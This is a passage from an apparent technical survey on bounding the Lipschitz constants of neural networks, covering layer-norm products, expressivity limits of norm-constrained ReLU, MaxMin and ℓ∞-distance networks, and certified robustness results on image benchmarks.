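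For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the interval half-widths start at $\varepsilon u_0$ and are at most $\varepsilon u_k$ after k layers. The absolute-value product thus limits how much the intervals can widen at any input. They may widen much less at a particular input, because a neuron that is inactive throughout the ball has an interval of width zero.

The table shows this for the small network f(x) = ReLU(x1+x2) + ReLU(x1−x2), whose absolute-value product is 4. With radius 0.5, the half-width is at most 2.

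| Centre of the ball | True range of f | Computed interval | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 3 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| (−2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Interval propagation certifies every radius that the absolute-value product certifies at a given input, provided it also subtracts the class rows in the last layer. But interval propagation needs a new pass for each input and radius, while the absolute-value product is a single number for the whole network.

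Mao and colleagues show exactly how interval propagation loses precision in networks without activation functions. The true half-widths of the outputs come from $|W_K \cdots W_1|$, where terms of opposite sign can cancel before we take absolute values. Interval propagation uses $|W_K| \cdots |W_1|$, which takes absolute values before multiplying, so nothing cancels. For two layers, the results agree at every input only if no two paths from the same input coordinate to the same output coordinate have weight products of opposite sign.

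This condition is strict because it leaves at most 2d − 1 of the $d^2$ signs in $W_2W_1$ free when a two-layer network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights. Training with interval propagation brings a network close to meeting the condition, whereas ordinary training barely moves it in that direction.

### How much the bound improves

Pintore and Després computed the absolute-value product for 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. It averaged 0.55 of the ℓ∞ product, ranging from 0.29 to 0.80. They compared it with an ideal bound, the largest norm over all on-off patterns of the neurons, including patterns that no input produces. The ideal bound averaged 0.14 of the ℓ∞ product, so by these averages the absolute-value product was still almost four times as large.

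The improvement was much greater for a network built to approximate x² on the interval from 0 to 1. The network uses the formula

$$x^2 = x - \sum_{r=1}^{\infty} \frac{g_r(x)}{4^r},$$

where $g_1$ is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and $g_r$ applies the tent r times. Each hidden layer has two neurons for the tent and a third that carries the running total. With six hidden layers, the ℓ∞ product was 2,049, the absolute-value product was 7, and the true constant was 1.98.

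The vector u explains the difference. Its entries for the tent neurons start at 2 in the first layer and quadruple with each layer, reaching 2,048 in the sixth. The running total divides the r-th tent function by $4^r$, so each one adds exactly 1 to the absolute-value bound, for a total of 1 + 6 = 7. The ordinary product multiplies 2,048 by the row sum of the last layer, which is slightly above 1 because of the weight on the running total. The absolute-value product still exceeds 1.98 because it adds the effects of both tent neurons in each layer, although they are never active together.

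Pintore and Després also propose a bound, K4. It splits each ReLU slope into a constant 1/2 and a varying part between −1/2 and 1/2, so some weight matrices can be multiplied together, with their signs, before absolute values are taken. K4 was exact for this network, but it has $2^{\ell}$ terms for a network with ℓ hidden layers.

These results depend on how the network represents the function. Writing the tent as ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x−2) gives the same output, but the absolute-value product also grows exponentially with depth. The same calculation with u gives about 32 at six hidden layers, compared with an ordinary product of about 131,000. Rescaling cannot turn one representation into the other because it does not change where each neuron switches on.

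Pintore and Després also trained three small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, each with three strengths of weight penalty. With the better of their two treatments of max-pooling, the absolute-value product was between 23% and 54% of the ordinary product in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. For the largest network, trained without a penalty, the ordinary product gave an ℓ∞ bound of about 639,000, and the absolute-value product gave about 160,000. The strongest penalty reduced these bounds to about 20,600 and 6,600. It also reduced the accuracy of the networks from 97–98% to 95–97%. The experiments did not include a lower bound on the true constants, so we do not know how loose the improved bounds are.

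### Cancellation and nearly equal row sums

The absolute-value product does not help with cancellation between paths. In the small network, the second input reaches the output along two paths, with products 1 and −1. When both neurons are active these cancel, but the absolute-value product adds them:

$$|W_2|\,|W_1| = [1,\,1]\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = [2,\,2].$$

The ℓ∞ bound stays at 4, twice the true constant, and no rescaling can lower it. K4 is the average of 4 and the row-sum norm of W2W1 = [2, 0], which is 2, so K4 equals 3. Measuring the hidden layer in ℓ1 still gives the exact value of 2.

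Ignoring cancellation can make the bound arbitrarily loose. Tankman gives the example of two linear layers with matrices [[1, a], [0, 1]] and [[1, −a], [0, 1]], which multiply to the identity. The true constant is 1, the absolute-value product is 1 + 2a, and the ordinary product is $(1+a)^2$. For a = 100, these are 1, 201 and 10,201.

Rescaling also helps little when the row sums within each layer are nearly equal, because there is little imbalance to correct. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the absolute-value product equals the ordinary one only if all neurons with a nonzero output weight have the same absolute row sum. Latorre and colleagues consider this equality a worst case and expect the two bounds to differ greatly in practice.

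Wide random layers come close to this worst case. In a 1024×1024 Gaussian matrix, the absolute row sums typically differ from their average by only about 2.4%, and the largest is about 8% above it. The absolute-value product replaces the largest sum with roughly the average. This lowers the bound by about 8% per layer, or a factor of about 2 over ten layers, but leaves a factor of about 36 per layer.

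## What networks can learn under each norm constraint

Constraining a network's product bound during training can make the bound nearly exact, but it also prevents the network from learning some functions, and the norm determines which ones. For example, a ReLU network with a row-sum product of 1 cannot closely approximate |x|, although |x| has Lipschitz constant 1. The restriction is most severe in ℓ∞, where the best-performing networks replace weighted sums with distances or sorting.

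### Training against the product

Part of a product's looseness comes from how the neurons are scaled rather than from the function the network computes. Kuang and colleagues took the three-layer digit classifier, which had an ℓ2 product of 26.78, and searched only for a better neuron rescaling. In 31 seconds, the search lowered the product to 21.94, more than half of the way to the 17.88 that ECLipsE, the semidefinite method, took almost five minutes to find.

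Training can tighten the bound further because it can change the weights in any way that keeps the loss low. Anil and colleagues trained digit classifiers with orthonormal weight matrices and an ℓ2 product fixed at 10. The steepest slope they measured at the training images was about 8 for a ReLU network and close to 10 for a network with sorting activations. The ReLU network's looseness ratio was therefore at most about 1.25, far below the ratios of deep networks trained without a constraint.

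Kuang and colleagues add μ times the ℓ2 product to the training loss. They regularly multiply μ by the current product divided by the allowed limit, so μ grows while the product exceeds the limit and shrinks once it falls below. They also replace ReLU with two outputs, cos x and sin x. The squares of their slopes sum to 1, so this activation preserves the ℓ2 length of every small step. In ℓ1 it can stretch a step by up to √2, so the design is specific to ℓ2.

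The table gives training losses on handwritten digits for three of the ten limits. Sandwich and CPL are two layer designs that rely on the slope of ReLU never being negative.

| Limit on the ℓ2 constant | Product, cos and sin | Product, ReLU | Sandwich | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 27.8 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
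| 100 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The cosine–sine network had the lowest loss at seven of the ten limits. The differences hardly affected accuracy, which was between 98.05% and 98.79% on test images for every method and limit.

The ReLU column is more informative about the product itself. With ReLU, the plain product did better than both specialised designs at a limit of 100, but its loss was 7 to 11 times theirs at a limit of 10. In a second experiment, Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, with a limit of 1. The ReLU version was no better than principal component analysis, the best linear method, at the smallest of five sizes and was worse at the other four. The cosine–sine version's error was 12 to 24% lower than that of principal component analysis.

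### The absolute value function

A classifier can have a small Lipschitz constant and still be accurate. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* reports that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.392 away in ℓ∞ from the nearest image of another class. So some Lipschitz function classifies these images correctly with a guaranteed radius of 0.196, or 50/255, though it would probably generalise poorly to new images.

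ReLU networks trained with a penalty on the product came nowhere near this limit on handwritten digits, even on their own training data. Extra layers helped little. The paper traces the problem to functions as simple as

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The weight matrices are the column (1, −1) and the row [1, 1]. The product of their operator norms is 1 · 2 in ℓ∞, √2 · √2 in ℓ2 and 2 · 1 in ℓ1, so the bound is 2 in all three norms, but the network's true Lipschitz constant is 1.

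No other ReLU network for |x| has a smaller row-sum product. To prove this, list the slopes of a piecewise linear function from left to right, put a 0 at each end, and add up the absolute changes. For |x|, the list is 0, −1, 1, 0 and the total is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. We can limit this total for every neuron in a network with one input:

1. The input itself has the slopes 0, 1, 0, so its total is 2.
2. The total of a weighted sum is at most the sum of the absolute weights times the largest total among its terms.
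3. ReLU cannot increase the total. It sets the slope to 0 wherever the function is negative. The function enters such a stretch with a negative slope and leaves it with a positive one, so its slope already had to change by at least as much.

The total for the output is therefore at most twice the row-sum product, so a total of 4 requires a product of at least 2. By the same steps, the absolute-value product must also be at least 2. Adding the totals of all neurons in a layer, instead of taking the largest, gives the same result for ℓ1.

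A network with a row-sum product of 1 also cannot approximate |x| between −1 and 1 with a maximum error below 1/4. If a network stays within ε of |x| on this interval, its slope must be at most −(1 − 2ε) somewhere left of 0 and at least 1 − 2ε somewhere right of 0, so its total is at least 4(1 − 2ε). With a row-sum product of 1, the total cannot exceed 2, so ε must be at least 1/4. The function |x|/2 + 1/4 achieves this error.

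Oscillating functions are even harder to approximate. The slope of sin x moves between 1 and −1, and approximating n full periods closely requires a row-sum product of about 2n + 1, although the function's Lipschitz constant is always 1. This may explain a result from Gouk and colleagues, who trained networks with two hidden layers on data that follow a sine wave from −5 to 5, with a small fast oscillation added. When each layer's norm was at most 1, the networks failed to fit even the sine wave, in all three norms. Gouk and colleagues suspected the training process, since the sine wave has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But if the networks used ReLU, as the group's image classifiers did, then by the slope argument the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ product must be at least 3.57 for this stretch of the wave, which corresponds to a norm of about 1.53 in each of the three weight matrices.

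The argument does not carry over to ℓ2, because the spectral norm depends on the signs of the weights. The paper extends its result to ℓ2 by assuming that the spectral norm never exceeds the row-sum norm, which is false for a matrix with the single column (1, 1). Anil and colleagues give a correct ℓ2 result. If every spectral norm is at most 1, the activation acts entrywise and never decreases, and the gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, then the network is linear. No layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backwards through the network, so no layer can shorten it either. ReLU shortens it unless every neuron that affects the output is active, and a ReLU network whose relevant neurons are always active is linear. Such a network therefore cannot represent |x| exactly in ℓ2, but the result does not establish how closely it can approximate |x|.

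### Sorting activations

Anil and colleagues avoid these losses with the GroupSort activation. The version that sorts groups of two neurons, called MaxMin, maps (a, b) to (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only rearranges the entries, so it never shortens a gradient in any ℓp norm.

We can now write |x| as max(x, −x). The first matrix is again the column (1, −1), MaxMin returns (|x|, −|x|), and the last matrix, [1, 0], keeps the first entry. Both matrices have a maximum absolute row sum of 1, so the product of their ℓ∞ norms equals the Lipschitz constant of |x|. For ℓ2, we use the column (1, −1)/√2 and the row [1, −1]/√2, whose spectral norms are both 1, so this product is also exact.

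MaxMin also tightens the ℓ∞ bound for the small network f(x) = ReLU(x1+x2) + ReLU(x1−x2). The network's output is the largest of the four numbers 0, x1+x2, x1−x2 and 2x1. A first layer with row-sum norm 2 computes these numbers, and two rounds of MaxMin with row-sum norms of 1 select the largest. This reduces the ℓ∞ product from 4 to 2, the true Lipschitz constant.

The mixed chain with a p→∞ first layer and row sums in all later layers also gives a general theorem. If every factor is 1, networks with MaxMin activations can approximate every function with ℓp Lipschitz constant at most 1 on a closed and bounded region. The proof by Anil and colleagues has two ingredients:

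- **Matching two points.** For any two inputs, some affine function with constant at most 1 takes the same values there as the target. One row of the first layer computes it.
- **Taking maxima and minima.** If two networks satisfy the constraints, so does a network that computes the larger or smaller of their outputs. We place the two side by side, apply MaxMin to their outputs and keep one entry. Each row still belongs to only one of the networks, so no row sum grows.

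For any two inputs x and y, there is an affine function that matches the target at both. Near y, this function is at most slightly above the target. With x fixed, the minimum of finitely many such functions, for suitable y, is therefore at most slightly above the target on the whole region, and it equals the target at x. The maximum of finitely many of these minima, for suitable x, is close to the target on the whole region.

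Tanielian and colleagues give upper bounds on the size these networks need for ℓ2 inputs. A network with at most 3m² + m − 1 neurons can exactly represent any function that has Lipschitz constant at most 1 and is linear on each of m convex regions. For approximating a general function of d inputs to within an error of ε, their bound on the number of neurons grows like $(2\sqrt d/\varepsilon)^{d^2}$. With 784 inputs the exponent is over 600,000, so the theorem guarantees that a network exists but not that its size is practical.

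### The open question in ℓ2

The theorem covers ℓ2 inputs, but with the hidden layers measured in ℓ∞. Its proof fails for the usual ℓ2 design, which gives every layer a spectral norm of at most 1, because placing networks side by side can violate that constraint. For example, stacking two copies of the matrix [1] produces a column with spectral norm √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether networks of this design can approximate every function with ℓ2 Lipschitz constant 1. In experiments, they had not found a function that these networks failed to approximate.

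In practice, sorting helps a lot in ℓ2. Anil and colleagues trained networks with an ℓ2 constraint to estimate the distance between two probability distributions. The correct distance was 1, and to reach it a network had to learn a cone-shaped function with slope 1 everywhere.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
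| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The question still seems to be open, although there are several related results. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) reports that for a single input, entrywise activations with three linear pieces are enough. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual layers of the form

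$$x \mapsto x - \tau\,W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 2/\|W\|_2^2.$$

These layers have ℓ2 constant at most 1 because ReLU never decreases. The general rule for residual blocks adds the constants of the two parts, which gives a weaker bound of 3 when τ is at its maximum. With W = [−1, 1]/√2, no bias and τ = 2, the layer maps (x1, x2) to (max(x1, x2), min(x1, x2)), which is MaxMin.

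Murari and colleagues prove that networks of these layers can approximate every function with ℓ2 constant at most 1, but only if the first linear map has no norm limit of its own and the network as a whole has constant at most 1. In their second construction, every layer has an explicit limit, and d + 3 neurons per layer are enough for d inputs. This construction divides each hidden vector into blocks and measures the vector by its longest block, which mixes ℓ2 with ℓ∞. They note that their theory does not cover earlier implementations, which limit the first map to norm 1.

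### The maximum of many inputs

An entrywise activation that both rises and falls, such as |x| itself, gets around the ℓ2 result of Anil and colleagues. In ℓ∞ it does not help once there are two or more inputs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, consider networks with row-sum norms of at most 1 and any entrywise 1-Lipschitz activations. The functions they try to approximate are the order statistics, such as the maximum, the minimum or the median of d inputs, each of which has ℓ∞ constant 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, every such network has an error of at least

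$$\frac12 - \frac{1}{2d}$$

somewhere, whatever its size. This is 0.25 for two inputs and 0.499 for 784. The constant function 1/2, which ignores the input, has a maximum error of 0.5.

The vector m from the previous section gives a short proof. Its entry $m_j$ bounds the effect of input j, and the entries add up to the absolute-value product, which is at most 1 here, so some $m_j$ is at most 1/d. When k − 1 of the other inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, raising this input j from 0 to 1 raises the k-th largest value from 0 to 1 but changes the network's output by at most 1/d. The errors at the two points therefore differ by at least 1 − 1/d, so at least one of them has magnitude at least (1 − 1/d)/2.

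The limit is specific to ℓ∞. For example, use the absolute value as the activation and take the first matrix of the small network, with its output weights halved:

$$\tfrac12|x_1+x_2| + \tfrac12|x_1-x_2| = \max(|x_1|,|x_2|).$$

For inputs between 0 and 1, this function equals their maximum. The product of the layer norms is 1 in both ℓ1 and ℓ2, which equals the true Lipschitz constant, but it is 2 in ℓ∞. Constraining the Lipschitz constant to 1 in ℓ1 lets each input have an effect of up to 1 regardless of the others, while the same constraint in ℓ∞ limits the total effect of all the inputs to 1.

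Zhang and colleagues derive a similar limit for certificates. Their example uses black-and-white images with d pixels, labelled by whether any pixel is white. Any two different images are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a nearest-neighbour classifier can guarantee a radius of 1/2 for all of them. A network of the kind above can guarantee at most 1/(2d) for all of them. With 784 pixels, that limit is about a sixth of a brightness step.

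### ℓ∞-distance networks

An ℓ∞-distance neuron replaces the weighted sum with a distance:

$$y = \|x-w\|_\infty + b.$$

The neuron's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is 1 for any w and b by the triangle inequality, so there is no weight norm to constrain. The product bound for a network of these neurons is therefore also 1.

If every entry of w is −c and b = −c, the neuron computes the largest of the $|x_i + c|$ and subtracts c. For large enough c, the result is the maximum of the inputs. With c = 1, for example, the input (0.2, 0.7) gives 1.7 − 1 = 0.7. Each input can therefore have slope 1 in the region where it is the largest, and the inputs no longer have to split a total slope between them. Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to compute every order statistic on a bounded region.

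MaxMin networks can also compute a maximum, but only by comparing inputs in pairs, which takes many layers. Zhang and colleagues show that a MaxMin network with 784 inputs and nine or fewer layers has an error of at least 1/4 for some input values. The deepest MaxMin networks in the distance-estimation table above had seven layers. Sorting whole layers would avoid the problem, but it is slow and makes training difficult.

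SortNet sorts each neuron's inputs and takes a weighted sum of them, with absolute weights adding up to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest entry gives an ℓ∞-distance neuron. To avoid sorting during training, SortNet uses weights that shrink by a fixed factor ρ from one position to the next. For nonnegative entries, the weighted sum then equals the average maximum after setting each entry to zero with probability ρ, so training can replace the sort with one random draw and a maximum.

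SortNet certified 56.94% of CIFAR-10 test images at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 and 40.39% at 8/255. Competing methods, which track the possible outputs over a ball of inputs, typically scored 3 to 6 percentage points lower. On handwritten digits at radius 0.3, SortNet certified 93.40%, while a GroupSort network had only trivial certified accuracy.

### Ordinary accuracy under the three constraints

Results from before 2022 suggest that the choice of norm matters much less for accuracy on unperturbed images. In 2018, Gouk and colleagues limited the norm of every layer during training and tuned the limit separately for each type of norm. If an update pushed a layer's norm above the limit, they scaled its weights down. The table gives test accuracy for two types of image classifier. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values during training.

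| Network and dataset | No constraint | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 88.39% | 88.94% | 88.98% | 88.33% |
| VGG19 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 90.45% | 92.05% | 93.25% | 92.79% |
| VGG19 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 64.17% | 69.32% | 70.19% | 68.94% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.33% | 95.71% | 95.64% | 95.40% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 78.30% | 78.67% | 78.98% | 79.06% |

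ℓ2 has a small lead for VGG19, but not for the Wide ResNet, and no two norms differ by more than 1.3 points in any row. The constraints here served to prevent overfitting, and their limits were loose enough for good accuracy. The experiment therefore says little about networks whose product is small enough for useful certificates.

In 2020, Liang and Huang tested whether smaller layer norms protect against attacks. They added the average ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of the layers to the training loss of four CIFAR-10 classifiers. Under ℓ∞ attacks of size 1/255, ResNet-18's accuracy was 37.0% without the penalty, 38.9% with a weak ℓ∞ penalty and 20.0% with the strongest. The strongest penalty in either norm reduced accuracy under attack for all four networks. At 4/255 and 8/255, accuracy was close to zero with or without strong penalties. Networks trained on attacked images resisted attacks much better,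 but their layer norms were at least as large as those of ordinary networks.

Liang and Huang conclude that only the slope near the data matters. This is true for robustness itself, but a certificate requires a proven bound on that slope. Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as independent, since a network may resist every known attack even when there is no way to prove that it is robust, and a provable radius may be tiny. A known global bound certifies any input from a single evaluation of the network, whereas a local bound requires a separate calculation around each input.

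A small bound is useful only if the score gaps are also large, and an average-norm penalty does not encourage large gaps. Networks designed for certification use a loss that penalises small gaps. For a network with ℓ2 constant L and a target radius ε, one version penalises every training image whose correct class scores less than √2 Lε above the next-highest class.

### Designs for certified accuracy

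Most ℓ2 designs in the October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues give every layer a constant of 1, so they rely on a layer product in which every factor is 1. Many use orthogonal matrices. BRO computes its matrix as

$$I - 2\,\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top,$$

which is orthogonal for any θ with independent columns, so ordinary training can adjust θ freely. LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal by moving only along the set of orthogonal matrices during training. Instead of convolving, it shifts pixels to neighbouring positions, which only rearranges the entries.

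AOL, an ℓ2 design, also uses row sums. It divides each column of its weight matrix W by the square root of the corresponding absolute row sum of $W^\top W$, which guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1 without computing singular values.

Orthogonal matrices do not work as well in ℓ∞ or ℓ1. The only square matrices that preserve every vector's norm in these cases rearrange the entries and change their signs, so there is no continuous family to train over. This helps explain why the successful ℓ∞ networks do not use weighted sums as their main operation. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

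Brau and colleagues chose not to rank the ℓ2 designs because the best choice depends on the available memory and computing power, the architecture and the target radius. For ℓ∞, SortNet's 40.39% at 8/255 dates from 2022, so it may not be the current record, but it is higher than the 36.3% of the ℓ∞-trained network that Jiang and colleagues tested in 2024.

Randomised smoothing gives an ℓ2 guarantee for any classifier without using a layer product. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and Zhang and colleagues note that it can require 100,000 noisy copies per image. They also cite proofs that smoothing cannot give useful ℓ∞ guarantees beyond a radius of order 1/√d, the same factor that limits the conversion of an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞.
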